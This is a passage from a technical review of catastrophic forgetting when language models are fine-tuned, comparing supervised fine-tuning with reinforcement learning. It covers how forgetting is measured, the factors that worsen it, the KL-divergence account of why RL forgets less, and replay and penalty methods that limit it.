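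Real erasure also happens, but more slowly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model on the whole of an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned it on text that used only some of the expansions, half of them in the main experiment. The model quickly stopped producing the others, but for orders of magnitude more steps it could still predict what came next when they appeared in a prompt.

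The time until the model stopped producing the dropped expansions was proportional to 1/η, and the time until it lost their internal representation was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second, so a run that stops as soon as the model adopts the new behaviour would have gone only half as far towards erasing the old knowledge. The grammar is far simpler than English, but Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between the two times in a model pre-trained on bilingual text and fine-tuned on one language.

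### Counting forgotten answers

Most evaluations compare average accuracy before and after training, which can hide large changes. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 780 afterwards, it could have lost 20 correct answers, or lost 90 and gained 70. The gains don't help a user who needs one of the lost answers.

Harmon and colleagues therefore track each question separately. Forgetting, *F*, is the share of all questions that the model gets right before training and wrong after it. Backward transfer is the share it gets wrong before and right after. If the model loses 90 correct answers and gains 70 on a 1,000-question test, forgetting is 9 percent and backward transfer is 7 percent.

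Some of those changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the *k* options. If its accuracy is *a*, the share of questions it gets right by luck is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. They multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the product:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

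In the example, the correction for forgetting is 0.2/3 × 0.22, or about 1.5 percent, which leaves 7.5 percent forgotten. The correction for backward transfer is the same size and leaves 5.5 percent gained. The model could have forgotten at most the share it could answer without guessing, which is $(k\,a_{\text{pre}} - 1)/(k-1)$, or 73.3 percent, and it forgot about a tenth of that share.

The correction could be too small. It uses the error rate on all questions, but a model is likely to guess at the same questions before and after training. If they were exactly the same questions, three quarters of the lucky guesses would become wrong answers, and the correction would be 5 percent instead of 1.5 percent. But models often repeat the same guess, which produces fewer chance changes than random picking would.

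### A map of forgetting

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 benchmarks that cover close to 100 subject areas. A selection of their results, in percentage points:

| Further training | Resulting model | Forgotten | Most it could forget | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 60.4 | 6.2 |
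| Continued pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 60.4 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 58.6 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 54.5 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 72.3 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training of a mathematics model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 50.1 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
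| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 62.1 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning about code, large dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 62.4 | 6.7 |
| Mathematics, large dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 54.5 | 4.2 |

Six of these ten models lost less than a fifth of what they could have lost, which is milder than much earlier research on sequential training would suggest. OpenMath2 lost more than half. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had a net change of only 1.4 points, but this average conceals larger losses and gains that nearly cancel. Some of the smaller figures may be noise, since INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that further RL seems to have left largely unchanged, still showed 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 points of gains.

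The comparison uses published models that differ in data, settings and starting point, so it can't isolate the cause of any one loss. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for large datasets, although narrow data seemed to do more damage than a broad mixture. They also read individual answers and found that much of the apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the answer format. Some code models gave a number where the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages. The figures therefore combine erased knowledge, knowledge the model still has but can't access, and badly formatted answers.

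Losses also varied by subject. Instruction tuning caused Llama 3.1 8B to lose 25.3 points in the "culture" category but only 5.9 in science and technology. The culture category contains just two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about culture in general.

Multiple-choice questions may also miss the abilities that suffer most. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general capability scores by an average of 33.2 points in tests of abilities such as following instructions and understanding other languages. These losses can also undermine the skill that fine-tuning improved. For example, the MathIF benchmark requires a model to solve a problem while obeying a constraint such as writing only in lowercase, so a correct solution that breaks the constraint fails.

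### What makes forgetting worse or milder

The learning rate is the easiest of these factors to control. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on assistant conversations at a range of learning rates and tested them on six general tasks. Every run lost some general ability. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates lost more.

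The proposed explanation is that larger steps shift the model's internal representations more for the same reduction in training loss. The shift grows roughly in proportion to step size, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.10 and a step of size 4 lowers it by 0.25. Lowering the loss by 1.0 then takes ten small steps or four large ones. If the shifts add up, the small steps move the representations by 10 units in total and the large ones by 16.

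Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, reached a similar conclusion for domain data. A smaller learning rate greatly reduced the losses in general ability while keeping comparable performance in the target domain. Neither this nor any other method they tried removed the damage in every case. Some of the damage from a high learning rate may be reversible, since Palit and colleagues found that a high rate deepened the temporary collapse in their experiments.

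An automated tuning system that receives only the target score has no basis for selecting the lower of two learning rates that score equally well. A ten-hour limit favors the higher rate because it reaches that score in fewer steps.

More passes over the data usually cause more forgetting. In Rofin and colleagues' runs, the representations shifted fastest near the start and then kept drifting throughout training. When performance collapses early and then recovers, a run stopped at the lowest point looks worse than one that continues a little longer, but the model keeps slowly losing individual facts as training continues.

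Training on one domain can do the most damage to distant subjects or to closely related ones. Reasoning training of Llama 3.1 8B on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 produced gains of 35.0 points and losses of 3.3 in mathematics, compared with gains of 2.8 and losses of 29.0 in the culture category. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for Llama3-8B-Instruct after SFT on LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. Performance fell by 11.97 percent in engineering and 5.7 percent in physics, but by only 0.26 percent in history and 0.12 percent in business. The gradient formula allows both patterns. The dot product is near zero when two subjects rely on different weights, so training on one has little effect on the other. If they rely on the same weights, it can be large and either positive or negative, so a closely related subject may improve or decline the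 most.

Larger models tend to forget less. Harmon and colleagues found that the s1.1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters forgot 7.7, 5.3 and 3.9 points. The trend is less obvious for Qwen2.5-Coder, where the versions with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters forgot 6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4 points. But the larger models also knew more to begin with, and as a share of what each could have forgotten, the losses fall steadily from 13 percent to 9. This may help explain why Yun Luo and colleagues (2025) found that forgetting increased with size among models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Size also limits what better training can achieve. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that limited capacity puts a lower bound on forgetting, even when the old data remain available.

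Longer pre-training can increase the damage from fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that a model with more pre-training can score higher than one with less before fine-tuning, but lower afterward. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss around the current weights. Theory and experiments on other networks suggest that training at a learning rate η lets sharpness rise to about 2/η. Developers usually lower the learning rate late in pre-training, and a tenfold cut raises that ceiling tenfold. The model then sits in a narrower valley, where a fine-tuning step of the same size raises the old loss more, as the second-order term predicts.

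SmolLM3-3B is a useful test because its developers held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training before lowering it. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout pre-training and found that sharpness and forgetting both jumped when the learning rate began to fall. This is a correlation in small models, and they don't claim to have proved the cause. If the explanation is right, the finished checkpoint, which developers release and nearly everyone fine-tunes, is more fragile than the earlier ones.

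## Why reinforcement learning usually forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

When SFT and RL bring a model to the same score on a new task, the RL version has usually kept more of its other abilities. Several research groups reported this in 2025, and the results of most later experiments were consistent with it. The groups disagree about the cause, though, and by late 2026 RL had in some cases damaged an ability almost as badly as SFT did.

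### Comparing the methods at equal skill

Comparing one SFT run with one RL run can be misleading, because a run that learns little often forgets little too. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with each method under different settings, and plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its accuracy on old ones. They then compared each method's Pareto frontier, the set of models where neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other. Where the RL frontier lies above the SFT frontier, the best RL model is more accurate on old tasks than the best SFT model with the same accuracy on the new task.

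They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and tested its older abilities on six benchmarks, including IFEval and tests of general knowledge and programming. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. The SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and from GPT-4o in chemistry. For RL on the language models, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no penalty on KL(new‖old).

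The RL models improved on the new tasks while their old scores stayed nearly level. SFT caused substantial losses in old scores, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop elsewhere. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their older abilities at first but lost them quickly as their accuracy on the new task rose. SFT models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off. The two methods' learning-rate ranges overlapped, so learning rate probably doesn't explain the result.

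Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average loss on the other tasks, which included two safety tests. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the responses. The results for the two larger models, in percentage points, were:

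| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

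A negative loss means a small improvement. SFT learned clearly more than RL only on instruction following. SFT also damaged ordinary conversation. On a benchmark that compares chat responses with GPT-4's, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 41.6 percent before training, 0.0 percent after SFT on the Countdown number puzzles, and 42.0 percent after RL on them. Because SFT made only two passes over the puzzles, the fall to zero looks more like lost access to knowledge than erased knowledge.

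### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to find out what determines the amount of forgetting. This required far more training runs than were practical with language models, so they built a toy version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network to name the item in 500 pictures of clothing and to do a task they call ParityMNIST on 500 pictures of handwritten digits. In ParityMNIST, the network must output any even digit if the picture shows an even digit, and any odd digit if it shows an odd one. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different policies are perfectly accurate, as is the case for most requests to a language model.

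They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and tested it on the clothing. The RL reward accepted any digit of the right parity. SFT needs a specific label for every picture, so one version labelled all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1, and another divided the labels between 0 and 4 and between 1 and 5. With about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, they could compare many possible predictors of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for:

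| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

The RL runs and both kinds of SFT run fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL(old‖new). A developer could compute this divergence without the old training data, because it needs only prompts from the new task. The fit was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which the paper attributes to noise in estimating both the divergence and the accuracy.

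The correlation alone could be misleading, since both divergence and forgetting tend to grow during training. The "oracle" experiment is a stronger test because it uses, for each picture, the distribution of labels that is always correct but changes the network's outputs as little as possible. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network's balance of new and old skill. The SFT algorithm was the same throughout and only the labels changed, so in this task at least, RL's advantage comes from the responses it trains on. Nobody can calculate the oracle labels for a real language model, because it has too many possible responses.

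These experiments also count against the explanation that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Other researchers had observed that many weights stay exactly the same during RL. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small changes. When they used a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the model and performance was identical.

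### Why RL stays near the starting model

Suppose a starting model has three possible answers to a question. Two are right, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and one is wrong, with probability 0.6. If we remove the wrong answer and scale up the right ones in proportion, the new policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0). Its divergence from the starting model, KL(new‖old), is

$$0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.3} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.1} = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$$

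An SFT dataset that contains only the less common right answer pushes the model toward (0, 1, 0) instead, at a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both policies are always right, so they have the same accuracy, but the second has moved much further from the starting model.

No policy that is always right can have a divergence below 0.92. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model, $p$ for its total probability of answering correctly, and $q$ for any policy that gives only right answers. Then

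$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln\frac{1}{p} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{right})\big)$$

The term ln(1/*p*) comes from giving up wrong answers. In the example *p* is 0.4, so this term is 0.92 for every perfect policy. The other term comes from changing the balance among the right answers, and it is zero only if the original three-to-one ratio is unchanged. Moving entirely to the less common answer adds ln 4, or 1.39, for a total of 2.30.

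RL tends toward the solution closer to the original model because it samples the model's own answers. The common right answer turns up three times as often as the other, so it gets three times as much reinforcement. *RL's Razor* is named for this preference for the nearest solution. It proves that, with a reward of 1 or 0 and a finite set of responses, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL(new‖old) among all the always-right policies that the model can represent.

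The proof treats training as two alternating steps, one that reweights the current policy toward right answers and one that fits the model to the result. It assumes that the fit is nearly exact and that the set of possible policies has a convenient geometric shape, which, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, neural networks do not generally have. Real training also takes a small gradient step where the proof has a complete fit, and this changes the outcome. If three adjustable scores determine the probabilities in the example, small steps favour the common answer more than the theorem predicts. By the time accuracy reaches 99 percent, the policy is about (0.95, 0.04, 0.01):

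| Policy with 99 percent accuracy | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional reweighting: 0.74, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| Small gradient steps: 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.20 |
| Mostly the less common right answer: 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 2.16 | 3.25 |

RL still ends up much closer to the starting model than SFT trained on the less common answer does, but the RL model has almost stopped giving one of the two correct answers.

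The theorem shows that RL keeps KL(new‖old) small, but KL(old‖new) was the best predictor of forgetting in the toy task. The theorem could not have used KL(old‖new), because that measure is infinite for any policy that never gives an answer the starting model sometimes gave. The two measures rank the policies in the table in the same order, and they predicted forgetting almost equally well in the toy task. But they can disagree, so the theorem alone does not prove that RL forgets less.

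### The model's own responses

To find out whether RL's advantage comes from on-policy data or from training against errors, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of responses | Right responses only | Right and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | SFT | SimPO |
| The model in training | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |

SimPO trains a model to prefer right responses over wrong ones, while 1–0 REINFORCE applies the SFT loss to the model's own right responses. SimPO preserved old abilities about as badly as SFT, while 1–0 REINFORCE did about as well as GRPO. On-policy data therefore mattered more than training against mistakes. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because SimPO also uses a different kind of loss.

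Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Without the KL penalty, the balance of gains and losses was similar in every case except the Llama models trained on IFEval. Plain REINFORCE, which does not compare each response with others for the same prompt, learned much less but also forgot little. On Countdown, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, and neither method lowered the average on the other tasks.

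They also tested how recent the responses have to be. In Self-SFT, the starting model writes all the responses once, and the developer keeps the correct ones and trains on them for two passes. Models trained this way forgot heavily. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, more than the 28.9 it lost after SFT on the larger model's responses. In Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new responses before each pass. This matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Both procedures begin with responses from the starting model, so the difference presumably arises later, when the Self-SFT responses no longer match what the changed model would write.

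This is useful because generating responses once per pass is simpler and takes less compute than generating them at every step, as GRPO does. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student's own responses, relies on the same property.

A study with jigsaw puzzles suggests that the responses need not even come from the copy of the model in training. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them and trained two vision-language models, which read images as well as text, to work out the correct order. Neither model could solve any of these puzzles beforehand. GRPO could make progress anyway because the reward gave partial credit for each piece in the right place. The results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were:

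| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved (%) | Locating objects in pictures (%) | College-level questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 75 | 89.4 | 50.0 |
| SFT on bare answers | 400 | 80 | 32.9 | 22.4 |
| SFT on reasoning by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 78 | 52.5 | 46.1 |
| SFT on right responses from the GRPO run | 3,000 | 81 | 81.4 | 48.8 |

The SFT runs used the same learning rate by default, so the differences among them come mainly from the data. Training on bare answers did the most damage in the fewest steps. Training on responses saved from the GRPO run taught the puzzle just as well and preserved most of the old abilities, but it required completing the long GRPO run first. GRPO itself did better still, but it used a tenth of the SFT learning rate and a KL penalty, either of which could explain the remaining difference.

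Zhang and colleagues explain the results by how the gradients of the new and old tasks interact. Training on bare answers interacted strongly with the model's old knowledge, and training on reasoning interacted less. The starting model assigned low probability to GPT-4o's reasoning but moderate probability to the kind of reasoning found through GRPO. Pre-training had already made the latter kind compatible with the model's other knowledge, so strengthening it disturbed that knowledge less.

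### Selective updates

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering tasks in succession. By the end, accuracy on a task was on average 10.4 points below its earlier best with SFT, but only 2.3 points below with GRPO. On science questions, for example, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 76.1 percent with SFT and from 95.6 to 93.0 percent with GRPO. A text-only test had a similar result. After training on school mathematics and then on medical licensing questions, a model scored 71.3 percent in mathematics with SFT and 84.2 percent with GRPO. GRPO also did better on the medical questions.

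In the June 2026 version of the paper, they attribute this to selective updates. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled responses earn the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model toward the given answer even when the question is far beyond its ability. (Shenfeld's and Chen's groups, who discuss an earlier version, describe its explanation differently, as learning from negative examples or as an effect of how the method estimates advantages.)

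Selective updates may help, but they don't seem to be enough. Self-SFT also skips every prompt the model never answers correctly, and it still forgets heavily. When Lai and colleagues removed the prompts the model could not yet solve and then ran GRPO, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

Their main comparison also favours RL in two ways. The SFT learning rate was ten times the RL rate, and higher learning rates generally cause more forgetting. GRPO also learned less on some tasks. On questions about pathology images, SFT raised accuracy from 21.8 to 62.2 percent, while GRPO raised it only to 41.3 percent. A hospital that needed the higher accuracy could not use this GRPO run, even if it forgot less. Frontiers like Shenfeld's are designed to avoid such unequal comparisons.

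### When output divergence is a poor guide

If KL(old‖new) determines forgetting, runs with the same divergence should lose about the same amount. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate relationship. Across their two smaller models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation between divergence and loss was 0.52. Some of the results for Llama-3.2-1B show how the measure can mislead:

| Training | KL(old‖new) | Loss elsewhere (points) |
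|---|---|---|
| GRPO on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| SFT on IFEval | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| SFT on MMLU | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Self-SFT on MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 |

GRPO on Countdown had the largest divergence in this selection and caused no loss. A response's divergence is summed over its tokens, so tasks with longer responses may have larger values, and a limit that suits one task could be meaningless for another. But response length may not be the only reason, because the two MMLU runs trained on the same task and the one with the larger divergence still had the smaller loss. Each estimate came from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch between divergence and loss may be noise. In every case, GRPO still had a much smaller divergence and a smaller loss than either form of SFT on the same task.

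*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the model's internals. It uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the same source of science questions as Shenfeld's group, and searches for the model's "circuit", the set of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that its answers depend on. The starting model's circuit had 297 of the 576 heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52 percent of the original ones. After RL, it had about 296 and included 68 percent. Yet the RL model's outputs had diverged further from the starting model's than the SFT model's had, which suggests that a model can change its outputs considerably while keeping much of its original circuit.

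This is weak evidence against the KL account. The researchers measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld's rule concerns divergence on the new one. Their RL run continued from the SFT model, so they compared SFT with SFT followed by RL. The circuits were for chemistry questions, so their survival doesn't directly show that circuits for other abilities survived. Chance also accounts for much of the overlap, since 265 randomly chosen heads would include 46 percent of the original circuit on average, and 296 would include 51 percent. The SFT circuit had little more in common with the original than a random one would, which could reflect real reorganisation or a noisy search for circuits.

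### When RL forgets too

RL finds the nearest solution, according to the theorem, but that solution may be far from the starting model. By the earlier formula, every perfect policy is at least ln(1/*p*) from the starting model, where *p* is the starting probability of a right answer. This minimum distance is 0.92 when *p* is 0.4, but 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and 9.2 when it is 0.0001. Chen and colleagues observed the effect of distance in a simulation that represents old knowledge and a new skill as two bell curves. RL could usually move the new curve into place without disturbing the old one. When they put the target much further away, RL began to lose the old knowledge as well.

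The toy task with digits and clothing shows the same sensitivity. Shenfeld's group pre-trained the network on both tasks, so it had already learned something about parity before fine-tuning. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a similar network on clothing alone and then trained it on parity with GRPO. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7 to 16.7 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Whether RL preserves old abilities on this task therefore seems to depend on what the network learned in pre-training.

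In robotics, the type of model and the way the update changes its weights also matter. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained robot-control models on a sequence of tasks using GRPO and LoRA, with no special protection against forgetting. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

| Set-up | Average success at the end (%) | Change from the starting model (points) | Forgetting (points) |
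|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, LoRA and a large pre-trained model | 81.2 | +24.3 | 0.3 |
| SFT instead of GRPO | 29.9 | −27.0 | 78.7 |
| All weights trained instead of LoRA | 7.3 | −49.6 | 40.9 |
| Small model with 12 million parameters | 13.1 | −53.7 | 11.4 |

Forgetting here is the average drop on a task after the model has trained on it. The small model's figure looks mild only because it had so little success left to lose. On-policy RL was therefore not enough in this setting without both a large pre-trained model and LoRA. Runs missing either one ended far below their starting level even on the tasks they trained on, which is worse than losing old skills while learning new ones.

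Hu and colleagues suggest that a large model has more directions in which its weights can move without affecting old knowledge. They measured the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the new gradient, and got 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. But they scaled each model's values by that model's own maximum, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

In their LoRA experiments, an update with a high rank of 512 used nearly as many dimensions as full training, 303 compared with 325 on average, but the model lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. This is more surprising, because LoRA is usually thought to reduce forgetting by restricting the update to a few dimensions. They point out that LoRA spread these dimensions more evenly across the layers. It also changed the weights about a tenth as much in total as full training did, which may be the simpler explanation. LoRA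 isn't always necessary, since Lai's group trained all the weights of a vision-language model with GRPO and saw little forgetting.

A divergence penalty can also matter more than the language-model experiments suggest. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier project, Video PreTraining, in which RL made progress and then collapsed when the researchers removed the KL penalty. They attributed the collapse to forgetting.

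The most direct challenge to RL's reputation for forgetting less comes from work on vision-language models. According to Kumar and colleagues, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argued that pre-training had already covered many of the tasks in the studies that favoured RL, and found that RL does forget over a sequence of newer, more varied tasks. Kumar and colleagues studied a single round of training, which is closer to what a hospital would do. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on navigation, puzzles or medical images, and tested them on ten other benchmarks.

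In the worst GRPO run, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 99.8 percent accuracy on the medical task, but its score for counting objects in pictures fell by 67.4 percent of its original value. The worst loss from SFT on the same task was 78.8 percent. The RL-trained models still wrote fluent, well-organised reasoning, but it no longer matched the picture. They described objects that weren't there or didn't check their count. This damage didn't show in the average over all ten benchmarks because scores in science and reasoning rose in the same runs. Shenfeld's and Chen's groups mostly report averages over old tasks, so they could have missed losses confined to one ability.

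The extent of the damage was hard to predict. GRPO's worst loss on the medical task was 56.6 percent for one small model, InternVL3.5-1B, and 13.4 percent for another, Gemma 4 E2B. With a KL penalty, the loss fell to 25.6 percent for InternVL but rose to 52.7 percent for Gemma. The penalty used prompts from the medical task, so it did not directly constrain the models' answers on other subjects. RL did far less damage in four text-only models, so using it to improve written summaries is probably less risky for a hospital than using it to improve the reading of scans.

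## Methods that limit forgetting

RL can't always replace SFT, for example when a hospital wants to teach a model its private coding scheme. Most methods for limiting forgetting therefore modify SFT. They keep old material in the training data, restrict how far the weights can move, or change how much each token counts in the loss.

### Replay of earlier data

Replay mixes examples of the old data into the new. Old data made up half of each batch in the earlier example with two weights, but real models may need far less. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pre-trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned them on text from 12 domains, with between 0 and 5 percent of pre-training text in the mixture. After about 1,500 runs, they fitted a formula for the loss on pre-training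 text:

$$L_{\text{old}} = L_{\text{old}}^{0} + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, *D* the number of tokens of new text, *N* the number of parameters and *p* the share of pre-training text in the mixture. The other constants depend on the domain. For PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, *B* is 474, so at *p* = 0.01 the factor 1 + *Bp* is 5.7. Mixing in 1% pre-training text therefore limits forgetting as much as making the model 5.7 times larger. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of medical text, the formula predicts that the old loss rises by about 0.38 without replay and 0.16 with it. For the largest model, the predicted increases are 0.09 and 0.07.

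Replay hardly changed the best loss on the new text, although the models took more steps to reach it. Bethune and colleagues recommend 1 percent replay as a rule of thumb, but they worked with small base models and measured only how well those models predicted text, not the other abilities an instruction-tuned model could lose.

Replay can also help the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, with the best share of general web text in the mixture, models learned instruction following as well as they would have with 1.87 times as much target data. The figure was 1.49 for mathematics and only 1.09 for code, which was excluded from the web text. There is therefore some reason to include replay even when an automated tuning system is scored only on the target task. However, the share of web text that most improves the target score may not be the one that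 best protects other abilities.

### When the original data is unavailable

A hospital that can't get a model's original training data has to find a substitute. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used an open collection of web pages. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five small tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines. Each task had 1,000 training examples, and all the runs used LoRA. They also tried a penalty on KL(new‖old), computed on the new task's data. The table gives averages over the models and tasks, in points, with general ability measured on six benchmarks that include IFEval:

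| Protection | General ability lost | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Stronger KL penalty (0.01) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| One replay example per new example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| One replay example and the weak penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Three replay examples and the weak penalty | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Without protection, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and finished slightly below the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model. Larger models lost more than smaller ones, contrary to the trend Harmon and colleagues found. Riemer's group chose the learning rate on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, so it may have been too high for the larger models. The tasks required little learning, which probably made old abilities easier to protect.

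Training on one replay example for each new example doubles the computation, and training on three quadruples it. The KL penalty requires an extra pass through the starting model, which increases the computation for full fine-tuning by about half. With LoRA, the penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory, because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged.

A language model can also generate its own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated text much like pre-training data when given only a start-of-document marker. Its output included the start of a clinical trial report and a Python program. The researchers fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and penalised KL(old‖new) on the replay text. This almost completely prevented declines in performance on science and general knowledge questions.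 The penalty worked equally well on the pre-training text of a different model, OLMo 3.

But when they trained on the OLMo text with the ordinary next-token loss, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that the ordinary loss forces the model to learn an unfamiliar kind of text, while the KL penalty only keeps its predictions on that text from changing. Ordinary replay of substitute text did help in Riemer and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't always harmful, but the KL version looks safer. The two groups also disagree about self-generated text, which Riemer and colleagues found too uniform to help. How the developer prompts the model may matter a great deal. The Verilog test didn't cover instruction following, the ability that most of the medical models in *MeditronFO* lost.

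Replay can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. In another experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, a 6-million-parameter model learned Spanish without losing English when pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter. After pre-training on 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could learn Spanish only by losing some English. When the model had spare capacity, replay allowed a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, so the model reached its target sooner.

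### Rewriting the training answers

SFT does more damage when the training answers are unlike anything the model would write. A developer can therefore ask the starting model to restate each reference answer in its own words, and then train on the restatements. One such method, SDFT, uses a fixed prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* that the model writes the restatement with the reference answer and the rewriting instructions in its prompt, so the result may still differ from what it would write given the question alone.

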